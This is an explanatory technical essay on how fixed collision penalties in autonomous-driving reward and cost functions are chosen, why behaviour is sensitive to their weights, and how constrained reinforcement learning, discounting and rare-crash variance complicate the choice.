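# Fixed safety penalties in autonomous driving: why hand-designed costs need heavy tuning and how sensitive behaviour is to them

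## What is a fixed safety penalty, and what does its designer have to choose?

A fixed safety penalty is a set number of points that a self-driving car's software loses when something unsafe happens, usually a collision. Engineers set the number before the car drives, and it stays the same on every street and throughout training. They need the penalty because the software chooses between actions by comparing their scores. If the score counted only metres travelled, nothing in it would favour stopping for a pedestrian.

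A car waiting at a junction to turn across oncoming traffic chooses several times a second whether to go or stay. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy more exactly as a map from each state of the world to a probability for each action. For the waiting car, it might give a 90 per cent chance of staying when the next oncoming car is near and fast. In reinforcement learning, the car learns its policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. At every step, a reward function adds points for moving along the route, subtracts a few for braking hard and subtracts many for a crash. The sum of the points over a drive is the return, and training pushes the policy towards the highest average return. The car will meet much the same gap thousands of times, with different drivers coming the other way,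 so if the crash penalty is too small, a policy that makes tight turns and usually avoids a crash will have a higher average return than one that waits.

Most methods also give less weight to later points. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write the discounted return as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a point ten seconds away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting alone therefore creates some incentive for the waiting car to take a doubtful gap now instead of a clear one later.

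A driving reward has to squeeze several aims into a single number, and the usual way is to add them up. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and give the general form as

r = w_safety · r_safety + w_progress · r_progress + w_comfort · r_comfort + w_rules · r_rules

where each w is a weight. They cite thirteen works that leave the weights out and simply add the terms, and nine whose designers tuned the weights by hand. The difference is smaller than it looks. A plain sum has weights too, hidden in the sizes of the terms: a reward of one point per metre and −100 per collision has already fixed how many metres a collision is worth.

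Many vehicles have no reward function and instead run a trajectory planner, a program that scores candidate paths with a cost function and selects the one with the lowest cost. Knox and colleagues, comparing terms across fields, explain that what reinforcement learning calls return is −1 times what motion planning and control theory call cost. The path with the highest return is therefore the path with the lowest cost, and 100 points lost for a collision become 100 points added. Abouelazm and colleagues say that the faults they find in driving rewards also apply to the objective functions of conventional systems. In practice, an engineer can change a weight in a planner's cost function and see a different path at once, because the planner uses that function while driving. Changing a weight in a learned policy's reward generally means more training, because the reward affects the policy only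 during training.

### A penalty in the reward, or a limit beside it

The weighted sum puts danger and progress on one scale. A designer can also keep danger in an account of its own. Let R be the return from progress, comfort and the rest, and let C be the safety cost, a count or measure of unsafe behaviour over the drive, such as the number of collisions. There are then two ways to state the task:

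- With a penalty: maximise the average of R − λC, where the penalty weight λ is a fixed number of points per unit of safety cost.
- With a limit: maximise the average of R while the average of C stays at or below d, the cost limit. This is constrained reinforcement learning.

An engineer who uses a fixed penalty chooses its weight and finds out after training how often the car crashes. The engineer can instead set a limit on the crash rate and let the algorithm find the weight. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which the algorithm raises when the safety cost exceeds the limit and lowers otherwise.

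Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, show that for any one value of λ the constrained problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. A fixed penalty is therefore a constrained problem with λ held constant. It also implies a cost limit, even if the designer never chose one. Suppose the best policy for λ = 50 crashes once in 1,000 turns. Any policy that earned more reward with no more crashes would score higher on R − 50C, so no such policy exists, and the car is already doing as well as it can under a limit of one crash in 1,000 turns. Going from a chosen limit to a matching λ works under certain mathematical conditions, but the solution may be a random mixture of policies.

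*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that a limit on safety cost is a more natural way to specify safety requirements than a penalty. Too heavy a penalty can keep a learning agent from exploring enough, too light a one can be hazardous, and the right balance may be extremely hard to find. A limit is also easier to interpret, since a person who has never seen the reward function can understand "one crash in 1,000 turns" but not "50 points". However, the designer still has to choose the limit, d. In the driving experiments of *Safe CoR* (2024), every collision or departure from the road adds 1 to the safety cost, and the cost limit is 0.02. The method also learns from two expert policies, one trained for reward under a limit of 0.5 and one for safety under a limit of 0.001. The evaluation includes a score of R − 5C, which again uses a hand-picked penalty weight.

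A limit on the average also allows an occasional crash. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish such a limit from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every time step. Instantaneous constraints are much harder for a learning algorithm to handle, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

### Three choices

Whatever form the penalty takes, its designer has to decide what counts as unsafe, how the penalty grows with danger, and how heavily to weigh it against progress. A mistake in any one of these choices can make the design fail, even if the other two are sound.

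The simplest rule counts only collisions as unsafe. Abouelazm and colleagues cite a dozen works that score safety this way, with a negative number for a collision and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a turning car that narrowly misses an oncoming car scores the same as one that crosses an empty road. To capture near misses, many designers use time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) computes it as the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they close. An oncoming car 30 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second is 2 seconds from collision. That counts as unsafe if the designer sets the threshold at 3 seconds, but not at 1.5.

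The same simulator can penalize unsafe driving in two ways that differ in which events count and how often. *MetaDrive* (2021), the paper that introduced a driving simulator of that name, gives −5 once, at the end of a drive in which the car crashes into another vehicle or leaves the drivable area. For constrained methods, it uses a separate safety cost that rises by 1 at every time step of a collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building. Its experiments set the limit on this cost at 1.

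The designer has to choose how the penalty grows with danger. A fixed penalty x doesn't grow at all, and Abouelazm and colleagues object that it treats a minor bump at low speed like a fast collision with a pedestrian. *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, still describes a fixed negative reward for any collision as the typical method. One alternative in the 2024 review is a penalty of x · (speed² + 0.5). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) uses C · (1 + 0.1 · speed), with speed in metres per second and C drawn at random between 0 and 1 instead of fixed. Under this linear rule, a collision at 15 metres per second, a normal town speed, gets about twice the penalty of one at 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, for the same C. Under the squared rule, in the same units, it gets about fifty times the penalty. Both rules fit the intuition that faster collisions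 are worse, but neither source derives its rule from injury data.

For near misses, the designer also has to choose whether the penalty is constant below the time-to-collision threshold or rises as the time to collision gets shorter. Another choice is whether the penalty depends on how long contact lasts. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of a simulator for urban streets, sets −1 for every time step of contact and lets the drive continue, so a long scrape gets a larger total penalty than a short, hard knock.

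The last choice is the weight, which sets how safety trades against progress. highway-env, a small simulator for highway driving, has about the simplest reward, with a speed term with coefficient a and a collision term with coefficient b. According to its documentation, multiplying all rewards by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratio of b to a matters. In *MetaDrive*, the car earns one point for each unit of distance along the lane, plus a little for speed and 10 for arriving. The crash penalty of 5 therefore equals the reward for five units of distance, and the car also loses whatever it would have earned by driving on.

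The designer must also choose whether a collision ends the drive. If it does, the car also loses all the reward still to come, which can be much larger than the penalty the designer set. But if the expected future reward is negative, the car may do better by crashing early, so highway-env forbids negative rewards.

Few of these numbers come from a calculation. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* set its scaling factors through preliminary tuning over repeated training runs, giving priority to collision avoidance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to use only the terms they need, since too many may make tuning harder and give the learner conflicting signals.

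### A reward from October 2026

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a policy for cars and trucks by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed store of recorded driving and tries nothing out on the road or in a simulator while it trains. The policy proposes a path for the next 3.2 seconds in 32 steps of a tenth of a second. The reward function scores such a path in one of two ways. If at any point the car collides, or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area, the whole 3.2 seconds return −5. Otherwise they return the discounted sum of 32 step rewards, each of the form

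r = p · (f_area · f_centre · f_direction · f_speed · f_ttc · f_comfort) − c_area − c_ttc

Here p is progress along the route. The car earns nothing for going backwards and no extra credit for exceeding the speed limit. The six factors measure how well the car stays on the route and the road, keeps to the middle of the lane, drives in the right direction and obeys the speed limit, how much time to collision it leaves, and how comfortable the ride is. Each factor is 1 for good driving and has a minimum of 0.1, except comfort, whose minimum is 0.5. The last two terms are extra penalties for coming close to a violation, one for leaving the drivable area by a smaller margin and one for letting the time to collision drop too low.

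Because the safety factors multiply the reward for progress, they can shrink it without making it negative, as Selim and colleagues intend. If the turning car cuts in front of an oncoming vehicle and the time-to-collision factor falls to its minimum, each metre of progress still earns a tenth of its normal value. While the car stands and waits, p is zero, so the product is zero whatever the factors are. Unless there is an outright violation, only the two subtracted penalties can make a path worth less than standing still.

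The −5 is a fixed safety penalty because it is the same for a scrape as for a full-speed crash, and the same whenever the collision happens. After a collision, the method also counts no future reward for that path. If full progress is worth one point per step, as the normalisation suggests, 3.2 seconds of faultless driving at the speed limit return about 27.5 points, and faultless driving without end would return 100. Most of the deterrent is then the lost future reward rather than the 5-point penalty. A car with an open road ahead loses much more than one stuck behind a queue.

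The constants that somebody had to set fall under the three choices, with two groups left over:

| What the constants settle | Values in Selim and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe | off-road limits of 0.3 m (near-violation) and 0.5 m (violation); time to collision of 0.95 s | 3 |
| How the cost grows with danger | time-to-collision factor runs between 0.5 s and 3.0 s; factor floors of 0.1 and 0.5 | 4 |
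| How much it counts against progress | −5; the sizes of the two near-violation penalties (not printed) | 3 |
| Speed and lane rules | tolerance of 0.5 m/s; default speed limit of 13.9 m/s; direction tolerance of 20° | 3 |
| Time frame | 32 steps; 0.1 s per step; discount factor of 0.99 | 3 |

That makes at least sixteen, not counting the thresholds that the comfort and lane-centre factors must have. During training, the method also subtracts two penalties outside the reward, with weights of 0.3 and 1, when a proposed path strays from the recorded driving or fits badly with how the surrounding traffic moved. These penalties measure resemblance to the data and have no direct bearing on danger. Selim and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker and stronger values of these two weights and found that moderate values did best, but their sensitivity analysis does not vary the −5.

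## Why does one penalty weight not suit every traffic situation?

A collision penalty determines how long the car will wait to avoid a given risk. But the possible waits and risks differ from one junction to the next, so the same penalty can produce sensible behaviour at one junction and unreasonable behaviour at another.

Take the turning car again, with only two terms in its reward. It loses 0.1 points for every second it waits and P points if it crashes. A gap appears in the oncoming traffic, and taking it carries a collision probability of p. If the car lets the gap pass, a safe one will come w seconds later. Going now costs pP points on average, while waiting costs 0.1w. The car therefore waits only if

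P > 0.1w / p

Three illustrative junctions show how the penalty P that gives the desired behaviour depends on traffic. At a quiet junction, taking the current gap carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a safe gap will come in 5 seconds. Most people would want the car to wait, which it does if P is above 5,000. At a busy junction the risk is the same, but the next safe gap is 120 seconds away, so the car waits only if P is above 120,000. At a saturated junction no safe gap ever comes. The best one carries a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the drive ends after 200 seconds whether or not the car has turned. Waiting until then costs 20 points, so the car goes only if 0.0002 × P is less than 20, which means P must be below 100,000. With a higher penalty it never goes. If the engineer wants the car to wait at the first two junctions and go at the saturated one, no single value of P works, because it would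 have to be both above 120,000 and below 100,000.

The car becomes even less likely to go the longer it waits at the saturated junction. After 100 seconds it can lose only 10 more points by waiting, and the highest P at which it would take the gap has dropped to 50,000. A human driver would probably become more willing to go as the minutes passed.

These penalties are easier to judge when converted into waiting time. With P at 5,000, one collision counts as much as 50,000 seconds of waiting, or about 14 hours. With P at 120,000, it counts as much as about 14 days. Neither figure looks absurd, and nothing in the reward function shows which is right.

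The threshold moved with the ratio of w to p, and both w and p depend on the traffic. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the point more generally in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which studies tasks in which an agent must collect several rewards, each up to a stated level. The penalty weights that bring the weighted problem close to the task with limits depend on the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For a car, those chances include how many vehicles are coming and whether their drivers will brake. The designer usually doesn't know them, and they change between a Sunday morning and a Monday rush hour.

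### Why behaviour jumps

An engineer who finds the car too bold might raise the penalty weight a little and expect a slightly more careful car. Suppose that training can produce only three policies, with the following returns and safety costs over the same stretch of driving:

| Policy | Return R | Safety cost C | R − 4C | R − 6C | R − 8C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
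| Middle | 60 | 4 | 44 | 36 | 28 |
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The bold policy scores highest when λ is below 6, and the cautious policy scores highest when λ is above 6. The middle policy never scores highest, because it beats the cautious policy only when λ is below 5 and the bold policy only when λ is above 6.67. Raising λ from 1 to 5.9 doesn't change how the car drives, but raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 removes all of the safety cost and more than half of the return.

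The middle policy is never the best choice because it lies below the straight line between the cautious and bold policies on a graph of return against cost. At a cost of 4, the line has a return of 64, while the middle policy has a return of 60. If its return were 65, it would lie just above the line and be the best choice for λ between 5.83 and 6.25, a range that an engineer who tried only 2, 4 and 8 would miss. With a return of 70, it would be the best choice for λ between 5 and 7.5.

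*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less of each. The company may well prefer the mixed site, for instance to satisfy clients with different interests, even though no prices for the two minerals would make it the best choice. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the policies that some set of weights can select. A policy can lie outside the hull even if no other single policy is better on every objective.

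The general rule follows from a reformulation that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. For each state s and action a, let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the car spends in s taking a. The return is then the sum of x(s,a) · r(s,a), up to a constant factor, and the safety cost is the same sum with c(s,a) in place of r(s,a). Both are linear in x, and so are the conditions on x, which only require the flow into each state to match the flow out of it. The achievable pairs of return and cost therefore form a shape with straight sides and corners.

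The policy that maximises R − λC lies at the last point a straight line of slope λ touches as it slides across this shape. That point is a corner, unless the line lies along a whole side. A small change in λ tilts the line but usually leaves the best policy at the same corner. At certain values of λ the line lies along a side, and any further tilt moves the best policy to the next corner. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and some chance of starting in every state.

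The best score doesn't jump when the policy changes abruptly. In the table, it falls steadily to 40 as λ rises to 6 and then stays there. An engineer who watches only the total score during a weight sweep won't see the switch, but plotting the return and the safety cost separately will show it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a case where every fixed weight fails. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every step solves the task, because it leads to a third of the time in each place. A fixed-weight version replaces the two requirements with a reward of 1 point for a step at the base and that site's weight for a step at either site. If both weights are below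 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays at that site for ever. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour policies that meet the requirements. They also ran the task with an algorithm that adjusts the weights as it runs. In round 989 of 1,000, the weight of one site rose past 1, and the agent switched from always leaving that site to always staying.

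### How large are the jumps?

Not every switch matters in practice. Li and colleagues also prove that neighbouring corners almost always differ in a single action in a single state. ("Almost always" means that the exceptions have probability zero, because they require exact coincidences in the rewards and transition probabilities.) If a model of the junction distinguishes thousands of combinations of gap length and speed, crossing a switch may make a difference too small for passengers to notice, such as changing the car's decision only for gaps between 4.1 and 4.2 seconds.

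But a single state can also account for most of the traffic. If a coarser model puts nearly every rush-hour gap into one category, changing "go" to "wait" for that category makes the car go from always crossing to never crossing. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a neural network that takes continuous positions and speeds as input, but something similar can happen there if most gaps are similar.

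When there are very many small corners, the edge of the achievable set looks like a curve, and the best policy lies where the slope of the curve equals λ. How strongly the car reacts to λ then depends on how straight the curve is. Compare two made-up trade-offs, each for costs from 0 to 10:

- nearly straight: R = 40 + 7C − 0.1C²
- more bent: R = 40 + 11C − 0.5C²

Two trade-off curves can both run from a return of 40 at no cost to a return of 100 at a cost of 10, and both can give a cost of 5 at a penalty weight λ of 6. Raising λ to 7 cuts the cost to 0 if the curve is nearly straight, but only to 4 if it is more bent. Behaviour is therefore highly sensitive to the weight for some trade-offs but not others, and measuring the sensitivity requires a weight sweep.

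The value of λ at which the car switches policies also depends on the traffic. Suppose that in heavy traffic the bold policy has a return of 70 and a cost of 20, and the cautious one has a return of 10 and no cost. The switch then occurs at λ = 3 instead of 6. A car trained with λ = 5 in each kind of traffic would drive boldly in the lighter one and cautiously in the heavier one. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating a limit, and when that price is fixed, the car's safety varies with the traffic. An engineer who picked 5 because the car's accident record looked acceptable in light traffic has learned little about how it will behave in other traffic.

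### Mixing policies and blurring the switch

Choosing between policies at random can reach the points between corners. If the car picks a policy at random before every drive, using the bold one 40 per cent of the time and the cautious one 60 per cent, its average return is 64 and its average cost is 4. That return is 4 points higher than the middle policy's at the same cost. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the achievable set is sure to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, only if random policies are allowed. With deterministic policies alone, a weighted sum can miss choices that no other choice beats on every count.

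However, no value of λ makes this mixture the only best choice. At λ = 6, every mixture of the bold and cautious policies scores 40, and at any other value one of the two pure policies is better than any mixture. To get this mixture, the engineer has to limit the cost to 4. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, that computes the best mixtures of this kind.

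The car needs very little randomness to meet a limit exactly. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward under K limits needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a matching result for discounted rewards, where a policy under M limits needs at most M more actions than one without randomness. With a single limit on collisions, the turning car could follow fixed rules everywhere except at one kind of gap, where it would choose at random whether to turn or wait.

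*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* notes that random policies are sometimes undesirable or even unethical, and gives the example of deciding a patient's treatment by coin toss. A car that drives boldly on 40 per cent of its trips may be acceptable on average, but the people it meets on those trips bear all of the extra risk. Randomising over one borderline gap is easier to defend, because the two options are nearly equal.

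Many learning algorithms add randomness for a different reason. They pay the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, which helps it explore. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an entropy bonus can smooth the best achievable score as a function of λ, provided that the policy is trained afresh for each λ. The effect on a single decision is easy to work out. With a bonus of strength α, the car takes the risky gap with probability

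1 / (1 + exp((pP − 0.1w) / α))

At the quiet junction with α = 0.1, this probability is 73 per cent for P = 4,000, 50 per cent for P = 5,000 and 27 per cent for P = 6,000. With α = 0.01, the car almost always goes at 4,000 and almost never at 6,000. The engineer therefore has to choose α as well as P. More randomness makes the car's behaviour change more gradually with P, but the car then still takes some bad gaps when P is well above the threshold. At P = 10,000 and α = 0.1, it takes about 1 in 150.

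Imperfect training also makes the switch between policies less abrupt. Near λ = 6, the three policies in the table score between 36 and 40, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best score could end with any of them. Averaged over many runs, the safety cost would then fall gradually as λ rises. This average doesn't help an engineer who trains one car, because two runs with identical settings may produce very different driving behaviour.

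The middle policy can also score highest if the designer gives up the plain weighted sum. If each policy has exactly the listed return and cost on every drive, scoring by R − C² gives the bold policy 0, the middle one 44 and the cautious one 40. Each further unit of cost lowers the score by more than the last, with the first taking off 1 point, the second 3 and the third 5. But the car then has to keep track of how many unsafe events have happened, because the penalty for the next one depends on that number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* explains more generally that once the score is no longer a plain sum over time steps, standard methods don't apply, and the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far.

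### Is the conflict between the junctions real?

An economist could reply that the engineer's wishes for the three junctions are inconsistent and that fixed penalties are not at fault. If time and collisions are all that matter, there is one correct exchange rate between them, and the car should use it everywhere. Yet the car waits 120 seconds to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is 1.2 million seconds per collision avoided, but goes at the saturated junction, where waiting would take only 1 million.

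Those two decisions together waste time. Suppose the car meets two busy junctions for every saturated one. If it follows the engineer's wishes, it waits 240 seconds and runs a risk of 2 in 10,000. If it instead took the risky gap at both busy junctions and waited the 200 seconds at the saturated one, it would run the same total risk and wait 40 seconds less.

Nobody would accept that swap, because the passenger would never get past the saturated junction. So the engineer cares about arriving as well as about time and collisions, but the reward function doesn't include arrival. If the car earns 10 points for completing the turn, the upper bound at the saturated junction rises from 100,000 to about 150,000, while the other two bounds hardly change. A penalty of 130,000 then produces all three wanted behaviours.

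Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome of a drive in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. They point out that the United States Department of Transportation already puts a value on preventing a death, $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose that waiting costs the passenger $20 an hour and that one collision in 1,000 kills someone. A point is then worth about 5.6 cents, and the deaths alone justify a collision penalty of about 209,000 points. With that penalty, the car waits at the quiet and busy junctions. It goes at the saturated junction if arriving is worth at least $1.21 more to the passenger than the time saved.

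I think this objection refutes the claim that no fixed reward function could handle all three junctions, but not the narrower claim that a fixed collision penalty can't make up for terms the designer left out. Most of the difficulty is then in identifying all the terms. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and various effects on people outside the car. Even progress is hard to define. If the car earns points in proportion to the distance covered, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though passengers would much prefer the second.

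They also mention a measure that counts a drive as a success if the car arrives within the time limit without a collision, and as a failure otherwise. It is not a weighted sum, so it has no penalty to tune, and it produces all three wanted behaviours. The car waits at the quiet and busy junctions because waiting makes success certain. It goes at the saturated junction because going has a 99.98 per cent chance of success and waiting has none. But the car would also wait three minutes to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, because the measure ignores delay within the time limit.

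Even with a single exchange rate between money and harm, the penalty per collision should depend on how likely a collision is to be fatal. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal at a fast junction and one in 10,000 in a car park, the calculation above gives penalties of 209,000 and 20,900. The correct exchange rate may also differ between places. Knox and colleagues argue that the weight given to each group with an interest in the car can vary with the region and its driving culture, so an ideal design might need several reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

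Even a person with consistent preferences may be unable to say how much of one goal they would trade for another. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* argues that setting weights in advance requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between real alternatives. The survey accepts that people can in principle put a number on almost anything, even the beauty of a view, by measuring how far house prices fall when something blocks it. But an engineer who can't say how many seconds a near miss is worth may still be able to watch several cars drive and pick one.

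Learning creates another problem that a correct exchange rate doesn't solve. Knox and colleagues observe that the quality of the current policy affects whether a given collision weight discourages crashes without also discouraging driving. If the penalty is 209,000 points, a beginner policy that crashes in one turn out of 100 loses an average of 2,090 points per attempt, but it would lose only 20 by sitting still until the time runs out.

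### Discounting and the length of a time step

A designer who has settled on an exchange rate can still change it by accident through the discount factor γ and the length of a time step. Discounting shrinks the cost of a long wait much more than the cost of an immediate crash. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the values that Selim, Cipriani and Johansson used, waiting costs 0.01 points per step, and the total for waiting n steps is 0.01 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99). However long the car waits, this never exceeds 1 point. The three junctions then give quite different bounds, if the reward again contains only waiting and an immediate collision:

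| Wanted behaviour | No discounting | γ = 0.99, steps of 1 s | γ = 0.99, steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 5 s at the quiet junction | P above 5,000 | P above 4,900 | P above 3,950 |
| Wait 120 s at the busy junction | P above 120,000 | P above 70,100 | P above 10,000 |
| Go at the saturated junction | P below 100,000 | P below 43,300 | P below 5,000 |

Without discounting, a penalty of 20,000 is far too small for the busy junction, but with short steps it is twice as large as it needs to be. Short steps also worsen the conflict between the busy and saturated junctions. With them, the two bounds differ by a factor of two, compared with a fifth without discounting, because the car loses about 1 point whether it waits 120 or 200 seconds.

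A collision also counts for less the further ahead it lies. With the same short steps, a crash 3 seconds away counts for only 74 per cent of P. The same P therefore deters the car more from pulling out in front of a vehicle than from speeding towards a blind crossing, where a crash would come later.

When the step length drops from 1 second to 0.1 seconds, the designer has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep the discount per second constant. Reward terms defined per step rather than per second also add up faster, so a waiting term of 0.1 points per step rises from 0.1 points a second to 1 point a second. The one-off collision penalty stays the same, so without discounting every bound on P becomes ten times as large. Li and colleagues warn more generally that an objective with a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even with a small weight, and that the designer may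 have to adjust the weights several times.

Knox and colleagues consider the undiscounted return the right measure for drives that have an end, but nearly all the papers they reviewed discount future reward, usually because it helps with training in deep reinforcement learning. Of the ten publications they examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

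## Why not simply make the penalty very large?

A designer who doesn't know how to weigh collisions against travel time could err on the side of safety and set the penalty at a million points. But while the car still drives badly, that penalty outweighs any reward it could get by moving, so it may learn to stay parked. Once it drives well, crashes can become so rare that training contains hardly any, and the penalty for each one then outweighs everything else the car could learn from.

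### Rare crashes and noisy averages

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that learns to overtake. A drive without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly, and a drive with an accident has a return of −r. Accidents with probability p therefore lower the average return by pr. When pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can still score higher than a careful one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that keeping the accident probability down to p requires r to be much larger than 1/p. They give one in a billion as an example of a suitable p, which puts r far above a billion.

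A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. Their Lemma 3 gives a lower bound on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If R = −r with probability p, and R lies between −1 and 1 otherwise, then

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + (1 − p))² = (p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)² ≈ pr²

where the approximation is for r ≥ 1/p. Suppose that p is one in a million and r is exactly 1/p, or one million. The three terms are then about 999,999, −2 and −1, so the variance is at least 999,996 and the standard deviation is about 1,000. With r at ten million, the standard deviation is about 10,000.

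Without accidents, the standard deviation of the return is at most 1, so 100 drives are enough to estimate the average return to within about 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the same precision takes 100 million drives.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which makes the actions in a drive more likely if the return was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the return. Suppose the method uses batches of 1,000 drives. About 999 in every 1,000 batches contain no accident, so the car learns only about overtaking from them. In the remaining batch, one drive ends in an accident and contributes −1,000,000, while the other 999 together contribute at most 999. The update then lowers the probability of every action in the crashed drive, including the sensible ones before the mistake. Engineers often reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a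 baseline, an estimate of the normal return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

If the chance of an accident on any one drive is p, a learner needs about 1/p drives on average to see one. With p at one in a million, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million drives contain none. The size of the penalty does not change this. Estimating the accident rate to within about 10 per cent takes some 100 million drives whether the penalty is ten points or ten million. A large penalty makes learning harder by adding noise from rare accidents to the signal about everything else.

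I think the argument is right about noise but overstates how large r must always be. If reckless overtaking raises the return from 0 to 0.5 and causes an accident once in 1,000 drives, any r above about 500 deters it. Huge values become necessary when the car has to choose between two very safe policies. If one has an accident once in a million drives and the other twice, and the riskier one earns 0.1 points more, r has to be above 100,000 for the car to prefer the safer one. Engineers can also raise p during training by staging dangerous situations in a simulator far more often than they occur on the road. They then have to correct for the higher frequency, or the car will learn to overestimate how often danger occurs.

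### Taking safety out of the reward

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose enforcing safety outside the learned part of the system. Their learned policy chooses only what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep a distance from each other vehicle. A non-learned trajectory planner turns these into a cost function and finds the lowest-cost path that satisfies hard constraints. The path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. The learned policy still maximises a reward, but that reward no longer has to prevent accidents through a huge penalty.

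However, engineers now have to write the constraints and decide what "close" means. They also have to choose weights for the planner's costs for speed, lane position and every other vehicle. A car that gives way, for instance, should reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle, and the planner adds a cost for any shortfall.

The safety guarantee also depends on the predictions. If another driver brakes unexpectedly, a path that satisfied every constraint may end in a crash. In the experiments, each path has ten points a tenth of a second apart, so it covers one second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second needs about two seconds to stop, even when braking hard. So the listed constraints don't rule out a path that is safe for one second but leads to an unavoidable collision in the next.

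Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the design on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some must cross to the other side. The simulator, the planner and the software that describes the surroundings were proprietary. They call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and left a comparison with other methods to future work. The test shows that such a system can be built, but not that it is safer than one with a well-tuned penalty.

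### The car that stays parked

The beginner in the last section lost less by sitting still than by trying to turn. Knox and colleagues warn that such a learner can get stuck in that behaviour, and a car that sits still gathers none of the experience it needs to improve.

We can calculate the workable range of penalties for a simple case. Suppose a completed drive earns 10 points, a crash incurs a penalty of P points and forfeits the 10, and staying parked earns nothing. The car can also learn to drive more carefully, which cuts its crash probability by a factor of ten but lowers the reward for a completed drive to 9.9.

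| Current crash probability | P above which extra care pays | P above which parking scores higher than current driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 111,000 | about 10 million |

No single P lies in the range for all three rows. With P = 50, the beginner keeps driving, but the car stops improving before it reaches one crash in 1,000. With P = 200,000, the expert has reason to be more careful, while the beginner parks.

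Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They treat the small weight as a temporary training aid, so the definition of good driving stays the same. Training can also begin with a reasonably good policy. In the example, a car that has learned from human drivers and crashes once in 100,000 drives would keep driving with P = 200,000. A penalty for waiting could also get the car moving, though some agents then learn to crash to escape it.

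The table's first row also suggests why training can begin without any explicit penalty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains agents by having them drive among copies of themselves, reports that collision penalties can make the learner's estimate of future reward too pessimistic unless it also gets enough positive reward early on. If a collision instead puts the goal out of reach, the lost goal reward acts as an implicit penalty and avoids this problem. In my example, that loss alone makes extra care worthwhile until the crash rate reaches about 1 in 90.

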